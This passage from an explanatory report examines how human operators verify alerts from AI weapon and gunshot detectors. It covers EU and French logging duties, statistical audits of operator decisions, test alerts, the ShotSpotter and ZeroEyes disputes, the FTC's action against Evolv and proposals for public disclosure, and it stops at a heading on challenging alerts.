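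If the system stored only "confirmed", an investigator would know that operator 27 had mistaken a tripod for a gun, and would probably blame the operator. The full record would also show that the station had recently lowered the alert threshold and that the old setting would have produced no alert. The operator had decided from a single still near the end of a long shift. A supervisor corrected the mistake more than a minute before the stop, but neither guard opened the correction. These details would give the station reason to consider restoring the threshold, playing the clip automatically, shortening shifts or changing how guards receive cancellations.

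The log should contain the image as the operator saw it, because someone who later replays the full video on a large monitor can see more than the operator could. It should also record the detector's version, because an updated model may give the same image a different score. A reason the operator types in a few seconds may be a justification thought of after the decision, but a colleague can still check it against the image, for example by looking for anything like a long barrel.

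A log of decisions also leaves out alerts that expired unread or that software suppressed. Conklin and colleagues warn that a filter meant to spare operators must not become an "unauditable gate".

### Logging duties in Europe

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and allow both the vendor and the deployer to monitor how it works. For most systems the article does not list any fields. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a watchlist, it sets a minimum:

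- the start and end of each period of use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item refers to the two-person rule. Where the law waives that rule for the police, the wording does not make clear whether the log must name an officer who checked alone. The minimum also omits the threshold, the score, the time taken and the decision. It covers only input that produced a match, so an auditor cannot use it to find wanted people whom the software missed.

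Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), fills some of these gaps in a non-binding guide. It suggests recording the model's version and configuration, the confidence of each identification, the camera used and any software updates. Its sample biometric log doesn't include the verifier's reasons, although its sample log for staff promotions includes the justification for each decision.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 19 places a matching duty on vendors. Each duty covers only logs that the organisation controls. If a vendor hosts the detector and the deployer employs the operators, the vendor may hold the scores and the deployer the operators' decisions, and only their contract can ensure that someone combines them. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The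 injured student at Antioch High School in Nashville sued more than fifteen months after the shooting. EU law doesn't apply there, but a European claimant who took as long could find that logs kept for only six months were gone.

Police who search recorded images for a suspect's face must also document each use in the relevant police file, show that record to regulators on request and submit annual reports, all without disclosing sensitive operational data. These duties take effect in December 2027, along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems.

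The AI Act's logs cover what happens in the system, but phone calls, radio messages and the stop itself happen outside it. French law went further for its trial of software that detected events at large gatherings. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 required automatic recording of alerts and a register, kept by the organisation in charge, of how alerts were followed up and who had access to them (Journal officiel de la République française, 2023). The prefect, the state's local representative, received weekly reports on how the software was being used and could suspend it. The prefect also reported to the data protection authority at least every three months.

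The article did not specify what an entry in the register should contain, so an entry reading "guards informed" might have been enough. The trial ended on 31 March 2025. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, has since considered a trial of such software for the 2030 Winter Games.

A deployer can also have a log and still lack evidence of oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often point to an organisation chart to show that someone supervises a system. It would instead ask for the reviewer's name and authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. Deployers need evidence of training too, as the missing attendance logs at Kenwood showed.

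### What the numbers can and cannot show

A deployer with good logs can calculate how often its operators dismiss alerts, how long they take to decide, how often two operators agree, and how often a confirmed alert turns out to be right. Each of these figures can have an innocent or a worrying explanation.

The dismissal rate depends on the detector as well as the operator. If π is the detector's precision, and H and F are again the shares of correct alerts and false alarms that the operator confirms, the share of all alerts that the operator dismisses is:

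D = π(1 − H) + (1 − π)(1 − F)

The log supplies D, but the other three quantities are unknown, and very different combinations can produce the same result. Both of these hypothetical operators dismiss 10% of their alerts:

| | Precision (π) | Correct alerts confirmed (H) | False alarms confirmed (F) | Dismissed (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operator, precise detector | 95% | 94% | 14% | 10% |
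| Inattentive operator, poor detector | 5% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The careful operator stops 86% of false alarms and the inattentive one stops 10%. A manager could not fix this by requiring a minimum dismissal rate, because operators could meet it by dismissing alerts at random.

Decision times can show that an operator did not check an alert, for example when the operator confirms it before the image has loaded. A normal decision time is much weaker evidence that the operator did check, because an operator who took ten seconds may have been studying the image or answering the phone. Quick decisions may also be right when the images are easy.

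High agreement between operators can arise without any skill. If two operators each confirm 98% of alerts at random, they will agree on about 96% of them. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is about zero for these two operators. A high kappa would show that they respond to something in the images, but not that they respond to the right thing, because two operators who both mistake every umbrella for a rifle would also have a high kappa.

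The outcome rate, the share of confirmed alerts that responders found to be right, comes closest to measuring correctness. It doesn't measure wrong dismissals, since nobody goes to the scene of a dismissed alert. It also depends on how hard responders look and what they write down. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of the French trial, reports that correct and false alerts were sometimes hard to tell apart. An "abandoned" bag whose owner is standing three metres away could count as either. Operators and responders therefore need to agree on what counts as a correct alert before their figures can be useful.

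Conklin and colleagues propose adding a measure of the share of real problems caught per unit of operator capacity, so that overloaded operators are not held to the same standard as rested ones. This measure also requires knowing which alerts were real.

### Test alerts

Airport security tests screeners with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage while they work. X-rays weaken as they pass through each object in their path, so software can combine an image of a gun with an image of a suitcase by multiplying the share of radiation that gets through each. The result looks much as it would if the gun were inside. A screener who spots the item presses a button and learns that it was artificial, while one who lets the bag through sees a message about the missed item. The machine records the result in both cases.

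The deployer knows the right answer for each inserted threat, so the share that a screener finds is a direct estimate of H. The estimate needs many insertions to be accurate. A screener who finds 16 of 20 has a measured hit rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 320 out of 400, it narrows to roughly 76% to 84%. For this reason, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), who studied whether such data can be used to assess individual screeners, recommended combining results over longer periods. They also recommended using a large, representative library of threat images and allowing for each image's difficulty. Otherwise a screener shown a pistol from the side will look better than an equally skilled screener shown it end-on.

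Data from groups of screeners accumulate quickly enough to reveal patterns. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used threat image projection records from a large airport and reported that, when bags arrived at a high rate, detection worsened the longer screeners were on task. A deployer could use results like these to set shift lengths.

Test items may also improve the check while measuring it, because they make threats less rare. In laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made volunteers readier to report a target during the rare-target periods that followed. The bursts mainly shifted the volunteers' cut-off (c) without raising d′, so the extra hits came with extra false alarms. A false alarm at an airport leads to another bag search, but one confirmed by an operator who can send armed police could lead to another incident like the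 one at Kenwood.

Real attacks are too rare to establish how well performance on artificial items predicts performance on real ones. Screeners may learn to recognise pictures they have seen before, or faint traces left by merging the images, and a stored library contains only the threats its designers thought of. Covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a dangerous item through the checkpoint, avoid these problems. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body searches and procedures as well as X-ray images, so the failures cannot all be attributed to screeners misreading images. They show why a good threat image projection score does not measure the performance of the whole checkpoint.

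Testing an operator who validates alerts requires inserted threats to estimate H and inserted false alarms to estimate F. The false alarms should be ones that fooled the detector. Tests of airport screeners only need inserted threats, because most of the bags they see are harmless. Old alerts with a well-established answer are realistic and easy to obtain, but they are not a representative sample, since deployers usually learn the truth only about alerts that somebody confirmed.

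A test alert about a gun could also reach the police if the operator confirms it. X-ray tests largely avoid this danger because the false image stays on the screener's screen. The system has to intercept the test alert after the operator decides and before any message goes out, which is impossible if principals or officers receive alerts while the operator is still checking. Deployers should also be ready to interrupt a test when a real alert arrives.

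### Second looks at dismissed alerts

A deployer can find wrong dismissals by having a different person review a random sample of dismissed alerts. Suppose operators dismissed 10,000 alerts in a year, and a second reviewer examines 300 of them and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The deployer can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the dismissals were wrong, which still allows for about 100 wrong dismissals in the year. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the sample size.

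The calculation assumes that the second reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer caught only 67% of them, the rate at which Edakoth and colleagues' participants recognised true matches, the same clean sample would allow for about 150 wrong dismissals. The sample should also include confirmed alerts, so that the reviewer does not know what the first operator decided.

When real threats are very rare, a clean sample is even weaker evidence about an operator. The hypothetical gun detector from the first section produced 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If an operator dismissed three of the nine real threats along with some 900 false alarms, a review of 300 of those dismissals would have about a 30% chance of finding no errors. The operator would have missed a third of the threats, although only a third of a percent of the dismissals were wrong.

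Reviewers can use their time better by checking every dismissal with a high score, a very short decision time or a poor image, and a random sample of the rest. They then have to weight the results, because an error found in a one-in-thirty sample represents about thirty errors, while an error found in a fully reviewed group represents one.

Sampling material that the software never flagged is far harder. The same hypothetical detector left almost 999,000 clips unflagged, and one of them showed a real threat. A reviewer who watched 10,000 of those clips would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The Comité d'évaluation listed measuring missed events among the difficulties of the trial, and reported that the French railway SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators.

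Better methods start from events that the deployer knows about. The deployer can investigate why any reported incident produced no alert, as investigators could at Antioch. It can lower the threshold for a short period, without sending anything to responders, and review the additional alerts. It can also stage events, as Britain's National Physical Laboratory did in a study of police face matching published in 2023. About 400 volunteers whose photographs were on a watchlist walked past cameras among members of the public, and at a commonly used setting the software recognised them 89% of the time. Occasional tests like this would provide the count of missed people that the Metropolitan Police's deployment table lacks.

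### ShotSpotter and the search for outcomes

Auditors have traced alerts through to the police response on the ground most thoroughly for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system that the American company SoundThinking sells to police forces. A company reviewer listens to each recording the software flags. If the reviewer decides it was gunfire, the alert appears on a police application. In Chicago, analysts in the police districts then asked the emergency call centre to send officers, though officers could also respond directly to alerts on their phones.

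The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers all 50,176 alerts between 1 January 2020 and 31 May 2021 that the company confirmed and the city sent officers to. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes indicated evidence of a gun crime.

The inspector general reported that 9.1% of police responses led to evidence of a gun crime. That is the share of all 50,176 alerts. WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* applied the same percentage to the alerts with a recorded outcome, for which the correct figure is 10.9%. The missing outcomes matter more than this error, because officers recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, one in six. They could have raised the share of all alerts to 25.7% at most, and only if every one of them had led to evidence of a gun crime,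 which is very unlikely.

The auditors also tried to link alerts to investigatory stops, in which police briefly detain someone. They found a matching event number for only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%. A keyword search found another 1,366 stops that might be connected. In many of the reports the auditors sampled from this group, officers had mentioned ShotSpotter only to say that an area had frequent alerts. The inspector general concluded that the system had changed how some officers saw and treated people in such places. Unverified alerts can therefore affect people who were nowhere near them, by shaping officers' general impression of an area, which a log of individual alerts would not capture.

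New York City's comptroller, its elected financial watchdog, published a similar audit in June 2024. In the months that the auditors sampled, police confirmed shootings for 8% to 20% of alerts. New York police sort alerts into three categories, which makes their figures more informative than Chicago's. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts, confirmed 122 as shootings, classified 47 as unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. Precision that month was therefore between 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was gunfire, and 95%, if all of them were. The comptroller also found that, in almost every borough, the system had met its contractual target for not missing shootings. It could meet that target regardless of how many alerts police failed to confirm as shootings.

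SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that missing evidence does not make an alert a false alarm. The company says the alert is itself evidence, with a recording, a time and a location, and that officers may find nothing because they came late, the shooter picked up the casings or witnesses had left. It also quotes the inspector general's view that the available data might not allow a well-informed judgement about whether the system was worth its cost. The company is right that the absence of a casing does not prove that no shot was fired, and critics who turned the Chicago figure into a false alarm rate of about 90% went beyond the audit.

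But the company's own figure can err in the opposite direction, by missing false alarms. SoundThinking reports a false positive rate of 0.5% across all customers, calculated by the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics. In Chicago, that rate would mean about 250 false alarms among more than 50,000 alerts. The calculation relied on errors that police customers reported to the company. An officer who finds an empty street cannot tell whether the shooter has left or there was never a shooting, and so has nothing definite to report. SoundThinking adds that police would stop trusting the system if it sent them on pointless calls. This is also weak evidence, because officers cannot recognise those calls as false alarms.

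A study cited by the Chicago auditors found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington led to an emergency call. This appears to support the company, because it suggests that residents usually don't call even when shots are real. However, the study used ShotSpotter data to count the incidents. If some of those were fireworks, residents reported a larger share of the real shootings than the study suggests.

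Neither audit can settle the dispute, because both start with alerts that the company's reviewers had already confirmed and rely on what officers happened to find. To measure the reviewers' accuracy, auditors would need recordings of sounds whose cause was independently established, such as test shots, filmed fireworks, and shootings that put someone in hospital. They would also need the recordings that reviewers dismissed.

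The Associated Press reported in 2023 that an internal company document gave reviewers broad discretion to overrule the software, and that by the company's account in 2021 they did so about 10% of the time. A reviewer who never disagreed with the software would be useless, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the changes made the alerts more accurate.

A changed classification became part of a murder prosecution in Chicago. Michael Williams spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the charge in 2021 for lack of evidence. His lawyers had argued in a court filing that the software first classified the sound as a firework, that an employee changed it to a gunshot, and that another later changed the location. The company denied altering evidence. The lawyers could make their argument only because records of the earlier classification and location had survived.

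### Costs, privacy and altered logs

Some of these checks take little time. At 30 seconds each, a second look at 300 dismissals takes two and a half hours. Recording outcomes takes more work, because a responder has to do it after every call, including the many on which nothing happened, and gaps in Chicago's records suggest that busy officers skip this step. Storing video is expensive, but a deployer can save a great deal by keeping only a short clip for each alert.

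Detailed logs also put operators under close surveillance. Managers may be tempted to set speed targets when times are recorded to the second, and operators who fear punishment for missing a threat will confirm more alerts, which harms the people flagged. The AI Act lists software that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, and employers who use a high-risk system at the workplace must inform affected staff and their representatives beforehand. Deployers can choose less intrusive measurements. Conklin and colleagues note that body sensors estimate workload with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but they reject them as unsuitable for a submarine crew and prefer data from the vessel.

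Operators' names still have to be in the log, because nobody can ask an unnamed person to explain a decision. A reasonable compromise is to report results by team and identify individuals only for an investigation or for coaching. AESIA recommends recording who opens the log, when, and with what level of permission.

The people in the images have a stronger complaint, because most of those in dismissed alerts only resembled a threat. Keeping their pictures for an audit extends the intrusion, but deleting them at once would make it impossible to find wrong dismissals and would leave a flagged person with less evidence for a challenge. A deployer can keep the images from a random sample of dismissals, delete the others after a short period and keep the other log fields for longer. The French law took a similar approach to footage used to improve the software. It allowed only a selected sample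 to be kept, for no more than twelve months, and required its destruction by the end of the trial.

A log has little value as evidence if the organisation under investigation can rewrite it. The simplest protection is to add corrections as new entries and never overwrite old ones, so that "firework" remains visible after somebody corrects the label to "gunshot". To detect tampering, a system can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each entry and the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then changes its hash and every later one. An administrator with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the deployer should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, such as a regulator. These measures do not detect entries that were false from the start, such as a reason the operator made up or a cancellation time from a clock running five minutes slow.

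## Vendor secrecy and duties to disclose

Auditors can examine only the records that someone is willing or required to give them. When the vendor employs the operators, it knows how many alerts they dismiss and how it has configured the detector, but the deployer may see only the alerts the operators confirm. Parents and passers-by may not know that a detector exists until police respond to a false alert.

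### Who needs to know what

The harm from secrecy depends on who lacks the information. Operators who lack it may judge alerts by different standards. A deployer that doesn't know how many alerts its vendor's operators dismiss cannot tell whether the human check it pays for changes anything.

| Who | What they need to know | What they need it for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | What counts as a correct alert, how sure to be before confirming, and how earlier decisions turned out | Judging every image by the same standard |
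| Deployer | The threshold, test results from its own cameras, and the number of alerts dismissed | Placing cameras, choosing settings and deciding whether to renew the contract |
| Regulator | The data and methods behind the vendor's claims | Checking whether the claims are true |
| Public | What the detector looks for, how often it is wrong, and what happens to the people it flags | Deciding whether to accept the system |

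Not everyone needs all the information a vendor could disclose. A parent, for instance, would learn little from the alert threshold, because a score of 0.6 can mean different things in different products.

### A clarinet in Florida

ZeroEyes told the magazine Undark that its operators' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*). An image then appears with a green box around the object. According to ZeroEyes, the operator enlarges the image, which can take less than a second, and either presses a "dispatch" button or marks the alert as a false positive. A company leaflet, ZeroEyes (2026), adds that operators also look at other camera angles, when available, and assess the person's behaviour.

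On 9 December 2025, an operator confirmed an alert from Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into lockdown. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that an officer searched classrooms for a man in camouflage with a rifle. Dispatchers then said that, on a closer look, the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found a boy with a clarinet among the pupils hiding in the band room. The boy had dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day.

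Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had erred and said that sending police was better than not sending them. Whether he is right depends on the rule operators are supposed to follow. In its leaflet, the company tells customers that operators verify whether the object is a real firearm, and by that standard confirming a clarinet was a mistake. But Alaimo also said that school and police chiefs want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt", which would make the operator's decision correct.

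The choice between these rules is a choice about harm. Let q be the chance that the object is a gun, M the harm of missing a real one, and A the harm of a false lockdown. Confirming does less expected harm than dismissing when qM is greater than (1 − q)A, which means when

q > A / (A + M)

An operator who confirms an alert that has a 5% chance of being a real gun is therefore treating a missed gun as at least 19 times as bad as a false lockdown. Many parents might accept that ratio or a higher one, but they can't judge it unless someone tells them what it is. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that operators will lean towards confirming a weapon anyway when a computer has reported a gun and seconds may matter.

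According to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the school's letter to families also left out the student's camouflage and tactical vest, which reporters learned about from the police report. The letter described him as holding an instrument like a weapon. Kylee Ciullo, a parent who supports the system, complained that the omission led people to joke that a tuba would bring everything to a halt. She thought the software had done its job and the district's silence made it look worse than it was.

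### What the district would not release

Seminole County Public Schools, the district that runs the school, pays ZeroEyes $250,000 for its subscription. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that officials called the system an effective deterrent but gave no figures on confirmed threats. In an earlier Spectrum News 13 report, *Hidden program in place to protect Seminole County students* (2024), a father named Krieger wanted to know whether the system had worked and how many people it had stopped. School board members declined to comment, citing a media policy.

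Before the clarinet incident, the district had also refused a public records request, which appears in MuckRock's *ZeroEyes accuracy data*. The district said it kept no document showing the number of detections as the requester had defined them. It did keep the alert notifications, but argued that these could reveal the capabilities and weaknesses of its security system, which Florida law exempts from release.

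The second reason is a fair one for withholding the images, which may show where cameras are and what they can see, but a poor one for withholding the number of notifications, since the district could count them without releasing any. However, public records laws generally give access to existing documents and do not require an agency to compile new ones, so a deployer that never counts its alerts has no count to disclose.

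### Why nobody outside can calculate precision

In 2026 a ZeroEyes executive told the Las Vegas television station KTNV that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts that year, and that more than 160 of them had led police to apprehend someone. ZeroEyes' *Human-Verified Threat Detection* reports more than 7 trillion video frames, 4,659 notifications to customers (alerts that an operator has confirmed), and over 160 apprehensions for the period to 31 October 2026.

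The 160 apprehensions equal about 3.4% of the 4,659 notifications, but that percentage does not measure how many notifications were correct. ZeroEyes counts an apprehension whenever police or guards find the person linked to an alert and physically stop or detain them, whether or not an arrest follows. The handcuffing of Taki Allen over a bag of Doritos would therefore have counted if ZeroEyes had supplied the system. A correct alert may also lead to no apprehension, because the person has left or is carrying the gun lawfully. The number of correct notifications could be well above or below 160.

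The 4,659 notifications also include different kinds of alerts. The company's product now covers knives and intruders as well as guns, and a security worker at one Las Vegas school told KTNV that staff are notified even of something "somewhat suspicious". The number of frames is not a useful denominator, since someone who stands in front of a camera for a minute can appear in hundreds of them.

The missing numbers are how many notifications were correct, how many alerts operators dismissed, and how many guns the whole system missed. Two hypothetical vendors show why these numbers matter. Each sent 4,659 notifications, all about guns, and could truthfully report 160 apprehensions. In this simplified example, every alert their operators dismissed was false.

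| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notifications | 4,193 | 466 |
| False notifications | 466 | 4,193 |
| Alerts dismissed by operators | 400,000 | 10,000 |
| Guns missed | 221 | 466 |
| Precision of notifications | 90% | 10% |
| False alarms stopped by operators | 99.9% | 70% |
| Visible guns found | 95% | 50% |

ZeroEyes's other figures do not fill the gap. In January, ZeroEyes (2026) announced more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023. In a statement to Undark, it described a similar number as "fake and real guns", while its *Frequently Asked Questions* refers to over 1,000 dispatches of "actual weapons". In a May press release, ZeroEyes (2026) claimed "thousands" of accurate firearm detections.

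A total of 1,000 detections over three years is an average of about 28 a month. The company sent about 466 notifications a month in 2026, nearly 17 times as many. Rapid growth and the wider product range may each explain part of the difference. Many notifications may also have concerned no real gun. The company could settle the question by publishing what each notification turned out to be.

ZeroEyes' claims about human verification have changed too. In a 2024 flyer for Iowa lawmakers, *Proactive Protection from Gun Violence*, the company promised that verification would "ensure no false alerts". In April 2026, four months after the clarinet incident, its website still said that verification "ensures zero false positives". By June, the company had changed this to "minimizes false positives". The new wording is more accurate, but a school still cannot tell from it whether to expect one false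 notification in a hundred or one in two. The Iowa flyer also stated that the company never stores data on detections, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it keeps the detection images an auditor would need, using them to improve its software and prepare forensic reports.

### The action against Evolv

Regulators can act when a vendor's claims go beyond its evidence. Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to Louisville Public Media (2023), the scanners look for the type of metal used in weapons and mark the suspicious area with a box on a staff member's tablet. The staff member then has to validate the alert, usually by searching a bag.

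In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused Evolv of misleading customers by claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The complaint alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, the scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. After the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC's announcement gives no denominator for that figure. If half of the people scanned set off false alarms, a school with 1,000 unarmed students would search about 500 of them every morning.

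The FTC and Evolv settled. A court order of 5 December 2024, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but not schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days or bought 15 or more scanners. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the settlement but disputed the FTC's power to require Evolv to offer cancellation.

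The order requires Evolv to keep records of customer complaints and show them to the FTC on request, but not to publish its error rates. Rules against deception generally have this weakness, because they apply to what a vendor claims, and a vendor that gives no figures has none to defend. They also work slowly. Government Technology reports that Baltimore's city schools, a separate district from Baltimore County's, signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv while the FTC was still investigating.

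### What independent evidence exists

Undark cites a 2024 paper in *Security Journal* that found little or no empirical evidence that AI detection had prevented shootings in real settings such as schools. Beidi Dong, who co-wrote the paper, says that the algorithms perform well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how valid they are in practice. ZeroEyes says it does not claim that its 2026 outcomes mean a shooting was prevented.

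Most public knowledge of camera-based detectors comes from incidents, such as the missed gun at Antioch, the false alarms at Kenwood and Lawton Chiles, and a 2023 lockdown in Clute, Texas, after ZeroEyes wrongly reported a rifle. These incidents show that errors can happen, but calculating an error rate would require a count of all alerts. Incidents can still reveal problems that statistics would miss. Omnilert told Undark that the Antioch attacker had not brandished his gun in view of any camera running its software, and that it now advises schools to enable detection on all eligible cameras. A district's total number of cameras may therefore overstate the detector's coverage.

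Better performance data exist for other kinds of equipment. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes a 2021 test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in which Evolv's scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives 58% of the time. A school district in Rockford, Illinois, which had spent more than $2.5 million on its scanners, gave NBC 5 Chicago data showing that they had found five knives but had repeatedly raised false alarms on items such as laptops. These results show that a customer can release performance data, although they don't measure how well software recognises a rifle on video.

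San José, California, disclosed more about its trial of a gunshot detector made by Flock Safety. Wired's *The mystery of AI gunshot detection accuracy is finally unraveling* (2024) reports that the city's privacy office published results for the first four months. Of 123 alerts, 50% were confirmed gunfire and 34% were confirmed false alarms. Precision was between 50% and 66%, depending on how many of the remaining 16% were gunfire. That range is narrow enough to be useful because the city counted unresolved alerts separately from false ones and left few unresolved.

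Schools can test a gun detector with replicas when the building is empty and the police have been told. If the software detects a replica in all of 60 independent trials, the school can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the miss rate is below about 5%, at least for similar guns, distances and lighting. Some of this testing may already have been done, because ZeroEyes sometimes records its technicians testing detections when it installs a system.

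### Reasons for secrecy

The most serious concern about disclosure is that attackers will use published information to evade the detector. A map of the cameras that cannot see a gun clearly would help someone plan an attack. But ZeroEyes itself publishes that its software cannot detect concealed or holstered weapons, which is the most useful fact for an attacker. It also publishes a rule of thumb that an object must fill at least 0.1% of the frame to be detected. In a standard high-definition image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is about 2,070 pixels, or an object 90 pixels long and 23 high. An annual error rate, by comparison, would not help an attacker.

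Disclosing exact criteria is riskier when a detector looks for behaviour. If software flags anyone who stays on a platform for five minutes, a thief who knows this can leave after four. The public needs to know that the system looks for loitering, but the deployer can keep the time limit confidential.

Vendors also want to protect their investment. ZeroEyes' *Trusted by Design* (2025) attributes the quality of the company's software partly to "proprietary data we collect and own". A competitor could profit from that data or a copy of the model, but could not reconstruct either from the share of notifications that were wrong.

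The commercial objection to disclosure is harder to dismiss. The first vendor to publish its errors will look worse than rivals that stay silent, and critics may misread the figures, as some did with the ShotSpotter audit in Chicago. Vendors could also make their figures look better by defining errors narrowly, for example by counting a clarinet held like a rifle as a correct alert. Unlike voluntary publication, a common set of definitions that applied to every vendor would address most of these problems.

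### Graded disclosure

These objections support only partial secrecy. One compromise is to publish the detector's criteria and error rates, share its thresholds and test results with deployers, and give independent auditors full technical access.

A public school district that receives a camera-by-camera test report may have to release it under a records law, so it would need an exemption that covers the report but not the totals. Auditors would need the dismissed images and the ability to run the detector on their own footage, because a vendor's summary can only confirm what the vendor already believes. A vendor that chooses and pays its auditor may pick a lenient one. The public has to trust findings it can't verify, which is a reason to let auditors publish their conclusions without the vendor's approval.

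Some disclosure duties already exist. Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can demand technical documentation, training data and, under stricter conditions, source code, but they must protect trade secrets. In the United States, ZeroEyes advertises a designation under the SAFETY Act, which limits a vendor's liability after a terrorist attack if the Department of Homeland Security accepts the vendor's evidence that the product works. A school board sees the designation but not the evidence.

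### Existing duties and their gaps

Article 13 of the AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also explain the human oversight measures and help deployers interpret the output. This would give a police force much of what it needs to set up face matching. But like Article 14, the duty will not apply to face matching until December 2027 and will not cover most gun detectors. The accuracy figure describes only the detector, not the detector and operator together, and the vendor does not have to measure it on the deployer's own cameras.

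Deployers send the results of the impact assessment under Article 27 to the supervising authority. The assessment must describe the human oversight, who may be affected, the likely harms, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it handles complaints. Among private organisations, the duty mainly covers those that provide public services, so a shopping centre that matches faces would normally not have to do an assessment. Deployers of systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. An assessment made before first use cannot contain the deployer's actual error rates.

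The Act informs the public through registration. Vendors of most systems listed in Annex III must enter them in an EU database and include the instructions for use, so people outside the deployer could read the accuracy figures. Public bodies must also register their use of a system and summarise their impact assessment. Private deployers need not register, so a shopper could look up a face-matching product without finding out which shops use it. Systems for police, migration and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Vendors do not file the instructions there, and police forces do not file a summary of their assessment. Secrecy about a particular operation may justify leaving out some details, but it does not explain why the public should be unable to see that a force uses a type of system or how often that system is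 wrong.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about people or deal directly with the public. Its fields include the tool's performance, human review, staff training and routes of appeal, so it suits alert systems better than the EU database does. Government policy has required central departments and some other national bodies to use it since 2024. The requirement is not statutory, and it does not cover police forces, councils or schools. Bodies that must comply can still withhold information for reasons such as national security or law enforcement.

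For a school gun detector, a contract is often the only source of disclosure duties. Before signing, a deployer can ask for:

- monthly counts of alerts, dismissals and notifications, with what each notification turned out to show
- the installation test results for every camera, and permission to stage its own tests
- notice before the vendor changes the model or the threshold
- access to dismissed alerts for an independent auditor, and copies of its records when the contract ends
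- the right to publish totals and error rates

A vendor is more likely to agree to disclose information before the sale than after a scandal, and even more likely if several districts make the same demands. But deployers first have to know what to ask. When the Louisville school board considered Evolv's scanners, a spokesperson said that much of the information given to the board would come from vendors and the district's own research. Bargaining is even harder where state law limits the choice of vendors. Jacobs reports that in several states where ZeroEyes had lobbyists, lawmakers passed purchasing rules that effectively made it the only approved vendor.

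### What a useful public report would contain

A deployer could publish the following figures once a year without revealing a camera position, a threshold or anyone's identity:

- the number of cameras or sensors, and the share that run the detector
- all alerts, divided into those that operators confirmed, dismissed or never reviewed
- confirmed alerts by what they turned out to be: a real weapon, a replica, a harmless object or unknown
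- notifications that someone later cancelled, and how long the cancellation took to reach every recipient
- lockdowns, police responses, searches and detentions that followed false alarms, broken down by race, sex and age where the numbers are large enough to protect privacy
- known weapons or attacks that raised no alert, or that an operator dismissed
- the share of staged threats that the detector found, and the shares of real and false test alerts that operators confirmed

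## How a flagged person can challenge an alert

Contestability is the practical ability of a flagged person to have an alert explained and reviewed, and to have whatever caused a wrong alert corrected. A supermarket customer who is wrongly flagged needs this even if published totals show that the store's alerts are usually right. Legal rights are only part of contestability, because they achieve little if the deployer has deleted the images or nobody has the job of answering complaints.

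Suppose a supermarket in the European Union checks customers' faces against a watchlist. The software matches a shopper to a photograph of another woman, who once stole from the store. A guard compares the two faces on a phone, confirms the alert and tells the shopper to leave. To put this right, the shopper has to find out that there was an alert, obtain the record, get an explanation, have someone new review the match, get the cause of the error corrected and obtain redress.

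### Finding out about the alert

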